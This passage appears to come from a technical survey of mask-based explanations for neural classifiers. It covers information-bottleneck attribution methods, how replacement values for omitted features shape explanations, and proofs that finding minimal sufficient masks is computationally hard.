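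The guarantee is weaker for scores that are close to zero but not exactly zero, because small amounts of information add up. A region of 10,000 activations at 0.01 bits each may pass up to 100 bits, and 10 bits are enough to identify one of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, the collection of photographs used in the tests. The guarantee also applies to a hidden layer rather than the image. Each activation in that layer depends on a patch of pixels, so the pixels at a location with zero bits can still influence the activations around it. Testing whether the pixels themselves are unnecessary would require replacing them in the input.

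A more serious problem is that the loss rewards a high probability for the target class, not agreement with the network's original output. At the recommended β, the accuracy of ResNet-50 rose from 76% without the bottleneck to 98.4% with it, so the optimisation had found noise patterns that corrected most of the network's original misclassifications. Schulz and colleagues attribute this to the bottleneck removing negative evidence. A region with zero bits may therefore contain evidence against the class that influenced the original score. Squared distortion would penalise a mask that raises the score from 0.6 to 0.99, but this loss favours it.

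Even without these problems, the network may have used a region in its original decision even if that region scores zero, just as it may have used one left out of a sufficient mask. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that their method may discard some of the evidence when an image shows several objects of the same class. The defensible claim is that the higher-scored activations are sufficient, meaning that they still lead to the target class when noise replaces the low-scored ones.

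### Moving the bottleneck to the input

Adding the noise to the pixels would avoid the mismatch between layer and image. However, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) show in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* that IBA cannot simply do this. IBA assumes that activations are independent and normally distributed, which is reasonable in deep layers but makes it greatly overestimate the information in early ones. As they moved the bottleneck towards the input for a photograph of a broom, the broom faded from the heatmap.

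Their method, InputIBA, has three steps:

1. Fit an ordinary IBA mask at a deep layer.
2. Find a mask $\lambda_G$ over the pixels such that the noisy image produces the same distribution of activations at that layer. For this they use a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce samples that another cannot distinguish from the target.
3. Fit a second pixel mask Λ that keeps the prediction intact, using the result of the second step to set the cost of each pixel.

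For a pixel that lies $r$ standard deviations from its mean, the cost is

$$\ln\frac{1-\lambda_G\Lambda}{1-\Lambda}+\frac{(1-\Lambda)^2+r^2\Lambda^2(1-\lambda_G)^2}{2(1-\lambda_G\Lambda)^2}-\frac12\ \text{nats}.$$

At $\lambda_G=0$ this equals the information term in IBA, and at $\lambda_G=1$ it is zero for any Λ below 1. With Λ = 0.5 and $r=2$, it falls from 1.18 bits at $\lambda_G=0$ to 0.50 bits at $\lambda_G=0.5$ and zero at $\lambda_G=1$. Keeping pixels that matter to the deep layer therefore adds few bits, while keeping the others adds as many bits as in IBA.

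This makes the mask more precise, but the penalty is no longer an upper bound on mutual information. The bound holds in IBA because the comparison distribution $Q(Z)$ is the same for every image. In InputIBA, the mean of the comparison distribution includes the pixel's own value. A pixel with $\lambda_G=1$ can therefore pass almost without noise and add nothing to the penalty, although it transmits many bits.

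Zhang and colleagues also try to justify using log-loss in place of the mutual information between the target and the noisy input. They prove that both have the same optimum in a small neighbourhood of the input, assuming that all inputs there have the same label and the same distribution of noisy features. But if the label is the same throughout the neighbourhood, it has no entropy there, so its mutual information with the noisy input is zero for every mask. This is the same problem as with a single fixed input. Log-loss is still a sensible objective, but the theorem adds little support for it.

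On ImageNet, InputIBA located objects better than IBA, scoring 0.476 against 0.356 on a measure that compares the heatmap with the object's bounding box. When Zhang and colleagues deleted the highest-scored pixels first, the class score averaged 0.045 over the course of deletion for InputIBA and 0.090 for IBA, where lower is better. When they inserted those pixels into a blurred image, InputIBA scored 0.710 and IBA 0.713, a difference within the margin of error. Insertion is closer than deletion to a test of sufficiency, and InputIBA's finer mask brought no gain on it. Each InputIBA heatmap took 24 seconds on a graphics card.

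InputIBA extends the approach beyond convolutional networks, whose layers preserve the layout of the image. In one example from a recurrent network that classified film reviews, IBA gave every word a high score because the network's hidden states do not correspond to single words. InputIBA marked only some of the words.

### Selectors trained on many inputs

Chen and colleagues avoid noise in the features by training a selector, a model that outputs a set $S$ of $k$ features for any input. Their method, L2X (for "learning to explain"), looks for the selector that maximises $I(X_S;Y)$, the mutual information between the selected features and the classifier's output. They show that the ideal selector chooses, for each input $x$,

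$$S^*(x)=\arg\min_{|S|=k}\ \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\log\frac{1}{P(Y\,|\,x_S)}\,\Big|\,x\Bigr],$$

the set from which one could report the output with the shortest message.

For a classifier with a definite output, this expected log-loss is $-\log p(S)$, where $p(S)$ is the probability that the decision survives when the remaining features follow their distribution given the kept ones. The distortion from the previous section, $\tfrac12(1-p(S))$, ranks the sets in the same order. With this reference distribution, an ideal L2X selector and a rate-distortion explanation of fixed size therefore choose the same features. At (1, 1, 1), keeping $x_1$ gives an expected log-loss of 0.42 bits and keeping $x_3$ gives 2 bits, so both methods keep $x_1$ or $x_2$. The average over inputs no longer favours $x_3$, because the selector can choose different features for each input.

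In practice nobody knows $P(Y|x_S)$ for every set. A review of 400 words has about $2.6\times10^{19}$ sets of ten. Chen and colleagues replace the unknown probabilities with a single neural network $g$, which receives the input with zeros in place of the missing features. This gives a lower bound,

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log P(Y|X_S)\bigr]\ge\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log g(Y|X_S)\bigr],$$

with equality only if $g$ gives the true probabilities. They train $g$ and the selector together. Since choosing a set is a discrete step without a gradient, they use the Gumbel-softmax trick, which adds random numbers to the features' scores and turns the result into weights between 0 and 1 that are close to a discrete choice. After training, explaining an input takes a single pass through the selector.

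In the story of Alice and Bob, Bob now uses a separate model trained to guess the output from Alice's messages, instead of running the original classifier on a picture filled with random values. Covert and colleagues point out that the mutual-information interpretation holds only if this model, $g$, and the classifier both give the true conditional probabilities. If $g$ handles some informative sets badly, the selector learns to avoid them. Training the selector and $g$ together can also let the selector reveal the class through its choice of features, a failure that a later section examines.

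Chen and colleagues tested L2X with a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. When the network was given only the ten selected words, with the rest replaced by zeros, its prediction matched the original one for over 90% of the reviews. People who saw the same ten words agreed with the network on 84.4% of the reviews, excluding those they found neutral. For images of the digits 3 and 8, keeping four of the 49 patches preserved 95.8% of the predictions. Each task has only two classes, so guessing would match about half of the predictions.

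L2X fixes the number of features and does not charge for the information they carry. VIBI, which Bang, Xie and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Explaining A Black-box By Using A Deep Variational Information Bottleneck Approach*, adds that charge. It selects features $T$ that are informative about the classifier's decision and compressed with respect to the input, which corresponds to maximising

$$I(T;Y)-\beta\,I(X;T).$$

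Like L2X, it trains a second model to approximate the classifier from the selected features, which gives a lower bound on the first term. The second term needs an upper bound, for the same reason as in IBA. The weight β controls how brief the explanation is.

It is less clear how much this penalty changes the results in practice. *An Additive Instance-Wise Approach to Multi-class Model Interpretation* (2022) tried several settings of VIBI on film reviews. Raising the penalty's weight β from 0.1 to 0.3 changed the paper's measure of brevity only from 3.81 to 3.82, and faithfulness from 56.0% to 56.7%. The comparison covers a narrow range of β and comes from a paper proposing a competing method, so it does not settle whether the penalty is useful.

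*Explanation-based Counterfactual Retraining* (2022) questions whether VIBI needs to imitate the classifier and replaces the classifier's outputs with the true labels. The selected features may be useful for the task, but they no longer explain the classifier. If a classifier mistakes a wolf for a dog, the features that predict "wolf" do not explain its error.

### Transformers and image-text models

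Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, applied IBA to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. More recent work deals mostly with CLIP, a model that represents images and texts as vectors, with matching pairs pointing in similar directions. CLIP has no fixed set of classes, so the log-loss has no class label to use. M2IB, from *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution* (2023), instead uses the caption as the target for the image and the image as the target for the caption.

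Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, raise several objections to IBA and M2IB. The random noise makes the results vary from run to run, the result depends heavily on β, and a cost in bits is never negative, so it cannot mark features that count against the match. They replace the separate λs with a single number that scales all activations $z$ of a layer at once, and they let the noise shrink to zero. The score of an activation is its contribution to the similarity between image and text as λ rises from 0 to 1:

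$$A_i=\int_0^1 z_i\,\frac{\partial F(\lambda z)}{\partial(\lambda z_i)}\,d\lambda,$$

where $F$ is that similarity. The scores can be negative, and they add up to the difference in similarity between the original activations and all zeros.

This is the formula of integrated gradients applied to a hidden layer. Integrated gradients is an established method that averages gradients along a straight line from a baseline to the input. Using this formula removes the randomness and β, but the resulting scores are shares of a similarity and no longer measure information in bits. Zhu and colleagues prove that an upper bound on the information grows with λ even as the noise shrinks, but this bound is proportional to $\lambda^2\|z\|^2/\sigma^2$, so it tends to infinity for every λ above zero as σ goes to zero. Without noise, $\lambda z$ determines $z$ exactly, so halving λ removes no information.

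Zhu and colleagues tested the method on CLIP with three data sets. They kept only the highly scored features and measured how much the match between image and text fell, so a smaller drop is better.

| Data set | Image: M2IB | Image: Zhu and colleagues | Text: M2IB | Text: Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 0.27 |
| ImageNet | 1.16 | 0.90 | 2.60 | 0.42 |
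| Flickr8k | 1.47 | 1.45 | 2.08 | 0.46 |

The gains are large for text and modest for images, and they depend on the settings. On ImageNet, moving from the ninth layer to the third improved the image result from 0.90 to 0.69 but worsened the text result from 0.42 to 2.37, almost as high as M2IB's. On Flickr8k, the text result worsened from 0.38 to 0.83 when the integral was computed with twenty steps instead of five, even though more steps should make the scores more accurate. Some of the lead on text therefore comes from a coarse approximation of the integral, although the method stays well ahead of M2IB even with twenty steps.

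*TIB* (2026), by contrast, keeps the noise and learns a separate noise variance for each image-caption pair, alongside the mask. It otherwise follows M2IB's setup, with the bottleneck at the ninth layer and β at 0.1, so the choice of β that Zhu and colleagues criticised remains.

All of these methods add the bottleneck to a network that was trained without it, and the network may behave differently once noise replaces part of its signal. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026), a study of information flow in vision transformers, suggests including the bottleneck during training instead, so that the network is trained and analysed under the same conditions. Information that the noise blocks is then unavailable to the network in normal use as well. This approach requires training a new network, whose explanations do not apply to a classifier already in use.

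## What replaces the features that are left out

Macdonald and colleagues define distortion for any reference distribution and leave the choice to the user. That choice can change which features end up in the mask, even when the classifier, input and accepted error stay the same. For example, the three-feature classifier $(x_1 \text{ and } x_2)$ or $(\text{not } x_3)$ outputs 0 at the input (1, 0, 1). If every feature outside the mask is set to 0, $x_3$ is the only single feature that preserves this output. If they are set to 1, only $x_2$ does. To guarantee the output whatever values the other features take, the mask must include both $x_2$ and $x_3$. One feature is enough in each case above because the constant gives the other feature its original value.

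### From a constant colour to a generative model

Filling in a constant, such as black or the average colour, takes the least computation, because a single run of the classifier gives the distortion. This method assumes that the constant carries no evidence, which can be wrong in two ways. If a feature already has the constant's value, leaving it out of the mask changes nothing. With black filler, a mask for a white digit on a black background can therefore omit the empty space that distinguishes a 3 from an 8. The classifier may also respond to the filler itself. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) tested images that consisted only of filler and found that, for most fillers, the network still confidently predicted some class, so even an empty mask preserves a decision for that class.

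Replacing the omitted pixels with a blurred version of the image avoids flat patches, but the blur is computed from those same pixels, so Bob could not produce it from Alice's message. The blurred pixels still show rough colours and shapes, so a mask found this way shows which details are enough once the coarse picture is known. It can omit a blue sky that the classifier relies on, because the blur still shows the blue.

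Filling in the omitted features with independent noise treats them as unrelated. Macdonald and colleagues use the simplest form of this noise in their proofs, a fair coin flip for each binary feature. The survival probability is then the share of all completions that leave the decision unchanged. For photographs, however, nearly all completions look like static. A mask could preserve the decision in 90% of completions and still fail on every natural photograph that shares the kept pixels, because natural photographs are a negligible fraction of all completions.

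A Gaussian fitted to the training data, which Macdonald and colleagues use in the Frank-Wolfe paper, gives each feature a realistic average and spread. With a full covariance matrix it also reproduces the pairwise correlations among the replaced features. The replaced features still do not match the kept ones, because the draw ignores what Alice sent. For a Gaussian, a standard formula corrects this. If $S$ is the set of kept features and $R$ the set of replaced ones, then given $x_S$ the replaced features have mean and covariance

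$$\mu_{R|S}=\mu_R+\Sigma_{RS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}(x_S-\mu_S),\qquad \Sigma_{R|S}=\Sigma_{RR}-\Sigma_{RS}\Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\Sigma_{SR}.$$

Suppose two features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and Alice sends the value 2 for the first. Without the correction, Bob draws the second from a distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. With the correction, he draws it from a distribution with mean 1.8 and variance 0.19.

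Photographs are not Gaussian, so researchers use generative models for the same purpose. The obfuscation becomes

$$y=s\odot x+(1-s)\odot G(x,s,n),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, $s$ is the mask, $n$ is a list of random numbers and $G$ is an inpainting network, trained to fill gaps so that the result resembles real data. Because the filling depends on what the mask keeps, Kolek and colleagues let the reference distribution change with the mask, whereas the original definition fixes one distribution for all masks. They list constants, noise, blur and inpainting as common fillers, and count only inpainting as staying within the distribution of the data.

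Filling in the missing features with a generative model $G$ assumes that $G$ has learned how they depend on the kept ones. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) points out that no existing approach bounds the quality of such models. If $G$ draws implausible completions, the measured distortion is wrong by an unknown amount.

The two main methods are independent replacement, which draws the missing features without regard to the kept ones, and conditional replacement, which draws them from their distribution given the kept ones. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* calls these "off-manifold" and "on-manifold", because an input that combines unrelated parts generally lies far from the data.

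### Two features that always agree

Suppose an input has two binary features, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) occur, both are equally likely, and the input is (1, 1). Under independent replacement, Bob flips a separate coin for each missing feature. Under conditional replacement, he copies the feature he received, or flips one coin for both if he received neither. The table gives the probability that the decision stays the same for two classifiers.

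| Kept features | Classifier $x_1$, independent | Classifier $x_1$, conditional | Classifier $x_1$ and $x_2$, independent | Classifier $x_1$ and $x_2$, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| {1} | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| {2} | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| {1, 2} | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first classifier depends only on $x_1$, but conditional replacement makes $x_2$ alone sufficient because Bob can work out $x_1$ from $x_2$. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses this classifier to criticise conditional replacement in Shapley values. At (1, 1), conditional replacement gives each feature a Shapley value of 1/4, while independent replacement gives the full 1/2 to $x_1$ and nothing to $x_2$.

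Conditional replacement could mislead an auditor. Suppose a lending model reads only the applicant's nationality, and in its data the type of identity document always matches the nationality. A mask that keeps only the document type then always preserves the decision, but it does not show that the model reads nationality.

The second classifier outputs 1 only if both features are 1. With independent replacement, the mask must include both features for any δ above 1/2, because half of Bob's completions of a single feature contain a 0. Those completions, (1, 0) and (0, 1), never occur in the data. On every input that does occur, either feature alone determines the output, so the mask is twice as large as it needs to be for those inputs.

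The classifiers "$x_1$", "$x_2$", "$x_1$ and $x_2$", and "$x_1$ or $x_2$" all give the same outputs on this data, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal. Conditional replacement runs them only on (0, 0) and (1, 1), so it must give all four the same masks. Independent replacement can give them different masks, but only because their outputs differ on (1, 0) and (0, 1), which do not appear in the training data. Two networks trained on the same data could differ on those inputs just because they started from different random weights.

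### The case for natural inputs

Heiß, Levie and colleagues (2020), in *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities*, object to replacing missing features with noise or constant colours because the resulting input may lie in a region where the classifier never developed a sufficient decision boundary. A large distortion there does not show that the missing features mattered for the original decision, since the classifier may be responding erratically to an input unlike its training data.

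Heiß and colleagues built on FIDO, a method that Chang, Creager and colleagues developed for photographs in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* (2018). FIDO gives every pixel a probability of being replaced, draws masks of zeros and ones from these probabilities, and fills the gaps with an inpainting network. Its preservation version adjusts the probabilities so that the class score stays high while few original pixels remain. Whole zeros and ones matter because an inpainting network needs a definite set of missing pixels to fill, which a relaxed mask, with values between zero and one, does not provide. When Chang and colleagues instead optimised a relaxed mask and thresholded it before inpainting, the results depended heavily on the threshold. FIDO takes about a minute per image on one graphics card.

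One experiment compared six fillers within the same method, using 50,000 ImageNet photographs and a ResNet classifier. The three simple fillers were the mean colour, a blur and random colours. The other three filled the gap from the surrounding pixels, using a local average, a variational autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs images) or a generative adversarial network (GAN). The localisation error is the share of images in which a box around the mask fails to match a box that people drew around the object. The concentration score combines the area of the mask's box with the classifier's confidence when given only that part of the image, enlarged. Lower scores are better on both measures.

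| Filler | Localisation error | Concentration score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Local average | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Autoencoder | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| GAN | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The GAN produced the most concentrated masks but the worst localisation. Chang and colleagues argue that we should not expect a compact mask to fill a large box drawn by people. This is reasonable, especially as a box placed at the centre of every image had an error of only 46.9%. The GAN's masks also extended least outside the object's box. The simple fillers left more stray patches, which may come from artificial edges created by the mask. An earlier method, which trains a network to output masks and uses random colours as filler, achieved good concentration without a generative model, scoring 0.076.

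Chang and colleagues also replaced pixels in order of their importance scores and counted how many it took to lower the class score. FIDO with the GAN needed the fewest. They acknowledge that using the same GAN to fill the pixels during this test may have favoured it, but the other two context-based fillers also beat the simple ones.

None of these tests establishes whether the masks show what the classifier uses. Conditional replacement should produce smaller masks either way, because the inpainting network can restore evidence that the mask left out. In the example with $x_1$ and $x_2$, it halves the mask without changing what the classifier uses. Chang and colleagues randomly deleted parts of 1,000 photographs and found that the classifier gave the original class a higher probability when the autoencoder or the GAN filled the gaps than when a simple filler did. They attribute this to the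 filled images looking more natural, but it would also happen if the generative models had redrawn parts of the object.

Heiß and colleagues applied inpainting to the rate-distortion objective, first for a network that recognises instruments from single notes. They described each note by the magnitude and phase of its frequencies (how strong each frequency is and where in its cycle it starts). The mask determined which of these values a generator could replace. It kept the frequencies from 30 to 60 Hz for one guitar note and those from 100 to 230 Hz for one bass note. It also kept many frequencies whose magnitude was close to zero, which suggests that the classifier uses the absence of a frequency as evidence. Filling with zeros could not have revealed this, because it leaves silent frequencies unchanged.

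Heiß and colleagues then looked for one mask per instrument, treating the magnitude spectrum and the phase spectrum each as a single feature to keep or replace. Phase had an importance of 0.999 for guitars and 0 for strings, while magnitude had 0 for guitars and 1 for strings. Mallet instruments scored 0.217 for phase and 0.005 for magnitude, because replacing both spectra raised the distortion by less than the penalty for keeping them. The results show that rate-distortion masks can be combined with a generator, although this generator had not fully converged. Heiß and colleagues did not repeat the experiment with noise, so the results do not show that noise would have given worse masks.

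Their second experiment shows how the filler changes the explanation. A network estimated the strength of a radio signal across a city from a few measurements and an incomplete map. Its estimate included a shadow, an area of weak signal, where a building was missing from the map. The mask selected the measurements and buildings that led to this estimate. When Heiß and colleagues set the unselected measurements to zero, adding measurements to the mask usually raised the estimate, so the mask could show which ones raised it most. They also tried replacing the unselected measurements with predictions from a second network, which estimated the signal as if only the selected buildings existed. With fewer buildings in the way, the predicted signal was too strong, so the mask showed what lowered the estimate. In one setting it selected measurements in the shadow of the missing building, and in another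 it also selected strong measurements just in front of the building.

### The case for breaking correlations

Janzing and colleagues defend independent replacement with an argument about causes. They distinguish the features of a real object from the numbers that someone enters into a program. A person's age and years of work experience are related in the world, but anyone can enter any pair of numbers into a model. To find out what an input contributes, one has to ask what the model would output if someone set that input to a given value and left the others alone. Setting one number does not alter the others, so they should keep their usual distribution. In the notation of causal inference, where "do" marks an intervention, this gives

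$$\mathbb{E}[\Phi\,|\,do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}[\Phi(x_S,X_R)].$$

The average on the right does not condition on $x_S$. The argument requires only that the inputs cause the output, not knowledge of how the features cause each other in the world. The replaced features keep their correlations with each other, so the argument doesn't call for separate noise on every feature. In the example with "$x_1$ and $x_2$", drawing both missing features together raises the survival probability of the empty mask from 1/4 to 1/2 and leaves the other rows unchanged.

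To test the argument, Janzing and colleagues computed Shapley values for linear models $f(x)=\alpha_0+\sum_j\alpha_jx_j$, taking $\alpha_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$ as the correct contribution of feature $j$. They used simulated Gaussian data with three or ten features, and movement data from smartphones, training each smartphone model on three randomly chosen features. Across 1,000 runs on the smartphone data, independent replacement came closer to the correct values. In the simulations, it was most precise for features with a coefficient of zero, which the model ignores.

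The result follows almost entirely from the choice of the standard of comparison. For a linear model, Shapley values with independent replacement equal $\alpha_j(x_j-\mathbb{E}[X_j])$ exactly, apart from sampling error. A linear model also follows the same formula everywhere, so it can't behave erratically far from its training data, as Heiß and colleagues worry neural networks might. The experiments confirm that conditional replacement gives credit to features the model ignores, but they do not show that a deep network's response to random noise explains its response to photographs.

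In the Frank-Wolfe paper, Macdonald and colleagues side with Janzing and write that data-adaptive reference distributions "can even be detrimental for uncovering the reasoning of a classifier", citing Janzing and colleagues and Macdonald's earlier paper on the hardness of explaining networks. An inpainting network is particularly prone to this problem because it learns from the same kind of data as the classifier. Suppose a classifier recognises trains only by the tracks. If the mask keeps the locomotive but not the tracks, the inpainting network will probably draw tracks beneath it, and the classifier's score will stay high. A user who saw this mask would wrongly conclude that the classifier had learned what trains look like. Replacing the tracks with noise would lower the score and reveal the mistake.

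The disagreement is largely about which behaviour of the classifier needs explaining. An auditor who wants to know whether a lending model uses nationality has to break the correlation between nationality and the other features. A radiologist who wants to know which part of an ordinary scan was enough for a diagnosis has little need to know how the classifier behaves on random noise. The case for conditional replacement is stronger for images, where filling in the missing features independently almost always produces something unnatural. It is weaker for tables with few features, where unusual combinations are often possible and may well appear in the model's inputs.

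### Measuring the effect of the filler

Picard and colleagues studied how the filler affects tests that score explanations. They ranked more than 15 explanation methods by deletion, a test that replaces the highest-scored pixels first, using a ResNet-50 and over 2,000 photographs. The ranking changed substantially with the filler, so a researcher could choose a filler that favours a particular method. They also proved that the best method depends on the filler even for a linear model.

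The choice of replacement values can change which features a mask keeps. Take $\Phi(x)=x_1+3x_2$ at the input (5, 1) and suppose the mask may keep one feature. If we replace the other with zero, omitting $x_1$ changes the output by 5 and omitting $x_2$ changes it by 3, so the mask keeps $x_1$. If we instead add a random number between 0 and 1 to the omitted feature's original value, as in one proof from the literature, omitting $x_1$ changes the output by at most 1 and omitting $x_2$ changes it by at most 3, so the mask keeps $x_2$.

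Picard and colleagues then measured how well each filler removes evidence and how far it moves the image from the training data, using the network's internal activations for the second measurement. None of the fillers they tested, including inpainting, did well on both. They propose an image optimised so that the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are zero. This improves the trade-off, but the image has to be computed anew for each network.

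They also report that 80% of the score in the insertion test, which starts from pure filler and restores the most relevant pixels first, comes from images far outside the training distribution. This matters for rate-distortion explanations because a small mask also leaves a few original pixels surrounded by filler.

Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, fill gaps more convincingly than the GANs of 2018, but small masks leave little of the image to guide them. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses the diffusion model Stable Diffusion to replace the pixels that an explanation marks as important with plausible content from the class the classifier ranks second. It replaces patches of 16 by 16 pixels, because the model handles scattered single pixels poorly, and at most half of the image, because beyond that the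 model often adds another object instead. A sufficient mask that keeps 5% of the pixels would require replacing the other 95%, so this procedure does not directly apply.

Even a convincing filling reflects the distribution a particular inpainting model has learned. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026), which compares how people and image-text models describe scenes, tested how much this affected its results. It removed objects from photographs with a diffusion-based model, then repeated the removals with a GAN, producing 1,306 new scenes. The main findings held, including that the image-text models relied more than people did on an object's size and position and less on whether it was a person. This suggests that averages over many images are not very sensitive to the choice of inpainting model, but two inpainting models could still lead to different masks for a single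 photograph.

Other recent work accepts that explanations depend on the filler and treats this dependence as something to report. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) repeated an integrated-gradients analysis of one network with a different baseline, and the importance assigned to the variables changed markedly. It concludes that neither result is wrong, because each answers a different question, and that a variable may look important only because its value is far from the baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) counts such dependence as a failure only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the single correct one.

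One can measure a mask's survival probability under both independent noise and conditional replacement. In the two examples with equal features, {1} passes both tests for the classifier that reads only $x_1$. The masks that pass only the conditional test do so because Bob restores the missing feature from the kept one. If independent noise can produce every completion and the decision survives with probability 1, then no completion changes the decision, so it also survives under conditional replacement. When the probabilities are below 1, neither limits the other. For example, a mask that scores 0.95 with noise may score anything from 0 to 1 with conditional replacement.

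## Why the smallest mask cannot be found efficiently in general

Once the user has chosen a reference distribution and an accepted error, each decision has a definite smallest mask size. For the three-feature classifier, one can find it by listing all eight sets and computing the survival probability of each. Each additional feature doubles the number of sets, and an image of 28 by 28 pixels has more than $10^{79}$ masks that keep exactly 50 pixels. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that no method can find the smallest mask size quickly in general, unless a widely held assumption of complexity theory is false. The number of masks is not enough to prove this, since a route planner can quickly find the shortest of an enormous number of routes.

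### P, NP, PP and oracles

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions by how quickly the time needed to answer them grows with their length. The class P contains the questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning at most a fixed power of the length, such as its square or cube.

The class NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The standard example is satisfiability (SAT), the question of whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to make the formula true. Checking a proposed setting is easy, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method that finds one for every satisfiable formula. Most computer scientists believe none exists, which would mean that P and NP are different.

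The class PP covers questions about majorities, such as whether a formula is true for more than half of the settings of its variables. Finding one setting that makes the formula true is not enough to answer this question, and all known methods of counting such settings take exponential time in the worst case.

An oracle is an imaginary subroutine that solves any problem in a given class in one step. NP^PP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers an algorithm could check in polynomial time with an oracle for PP. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. An efficient algorithm for one complete problem would therefore solve the whole class efficiently.

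### Searching for a set and checking it

Wäldchen and colleagues consider a classifier written as a logical circuit, an input with $d$ binary features, and a number $k$. They ask whether some set of at most $k$ features is δ-relevant when fair coin flips replace the others. They prove that this problem is NP^PP-complete for every δ strictly between 0 and 1. The result also covers neural networks, because a network with weights of −1, 0 and 1 can reproduce any logical circuit at a similar size.

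The NP part comes from searching over sets, and the PP part comes from checking a single set, which requires counting the completions that preserve the decision. The theorem leaves out δ = 1 because a single completion that changes the decision is then enough to rule out a set, so checking requires no counting. Finding the smallest set is still hard at δ = 1, but the problem belongs to a different complexity class.

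The proof starts from the NP^PP-complete problem of deciding whether a formula's first $k$ variables can be set so that the formula is true for more than half of all settings of the rest. A mask can only keep a feature's value, not choose it, so Wäldchen and colleagues represent each of the first $k$ variables by two features, one with the value 0 in the input and one with the value 1. Keeping the first feature sets the variable to 0, and keeping the second sets it to 1.

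When the two features of a pair have different values in a completion, an extra random feature determines whether the circuit reverses its output. The circuit therefore outputs 1 on exactly half of these completions, so they cannot change which output is in the majority. Two further steps allow the mask to be chosen from all features and move the threshold from 1/2 to any δ.

### Checking a set by sampling

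Checking a set is hard only when its survival probability is extremely close to δ. With 100 replaced features, the probability can fall short of δ by less than $10^{-30}$. Sampling random completions cannot feasibly detect a gap this small, but few users would care about it.

Wäldchen and colleagues therefore introduce a gap γ. The algorithm must answer "yes" if some set of at most $k$ features is δ-relevant, and "no" if no such set is even (δ − γ)-relevant. Between these cases, either answer is acceptable. To check a set, it is then enough to draw

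$$n=\left\lceil\frac{2\ln 3}{\gamma^2}\right\rceil$$

random completions and accept the set if the decision survives in at least a share δ − γ/2 of them. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value, shows that this test is wrong with probability at most 1/3.

For δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.1, the test draws 220 completions and accepts the set if at least 85% preserve the decision. About 2,800 completions reduce the chance of error to one in a million. The number of completions depends on the gap but not on the number of features, so testing a mask for a photograph takes no more completions than testing one for an input with three features.

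The class BPP contains the questions that a randomised algorithm can answer in polynomial time with an error probability of at most 1/3. The gap therefore lowers the mask problem from NP^PP to NP^BPP. A randomised algorithm can now check a given set in polynomial time, but that still leaves the problem of finding the right set.

### Why a rough approximation is also hard

Finding a mask that is only somewhat larger than the smallest one is also hard in general. Wäldchen and colleagues show this by building classifiers that have a small sufficient mask exactly when a given formula is satisfiable.

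For the formula "exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is true", the construction replaces $a$ with a block of five new features joined by AND, so that $a$ is true only if all five are 1, and does the same for $b$. Every feature is 1 in the input to be explained. A variable is therefore true if the mask keeps its whole block, and false with probability 31/32 if coin flips replace all five features. Choosing which blocks to keep thus amounts to choosing which variables are true.

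| Blocks kept | Probability that the formula is true |
|---|---|
| none | 0.06 |
| $a$ only | 0.97 |
| $b$ only | 0.97 |
| both | 0 |

The formula is false on the input itself, where $a$ and $b$ are both true. The construction therefore takes the OR of the formula and a long AND of additional features, which are also all 1 in the input. The classifier then outputs 1 for this input whether or not the formula is satisfiable.

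For a formula with $n$ variables, each block has $q=\lceil\log_2(n/(1-\delta))\rceil$ features. The long AND has $m+p$ features, where $p$ is a small number that depends on δ − γ, and $m$ can be as large as one likes, provided it is bounded by a power of $n$. There are two cases:

- If the formula is satisfiable, the mask can keep the blocks of the variables that are true in a satisfying setting. This takes at most $nq$ features. The decision survives unless one of the other blocks happens to come out all 1, which has a probability of at most $n2^{-q}\le 1-\delta$.
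- If the formula is not satisfiable, the output is 1 only when the long AND is true. A mask with at most $m$ features leaves at least $p$ features of the long AND to coin flips, so the decision survives with probability at most $2^{-p}$, which is less than δ − γ. Every mask that passes must therefore keep more than $m$ features.

Suppose the formula has 10 variables, δ is 0.9 and γ is 0.4. Each block then has 7 features, and $p$ is 2. With $m$ = 10,000, the classifier has 10,072 features. Its smallest sufficient mask has at most 70 features if the formula is satisfiable and more than 10,000 if it is not. If an algorithm always returned a sufficient mask at most 100 times the smallest possible size, its mask would have at most 7,000 features in the first case and more than 10,000 in the second, so we could tell from the mask's size whether the formula is satisfiable.

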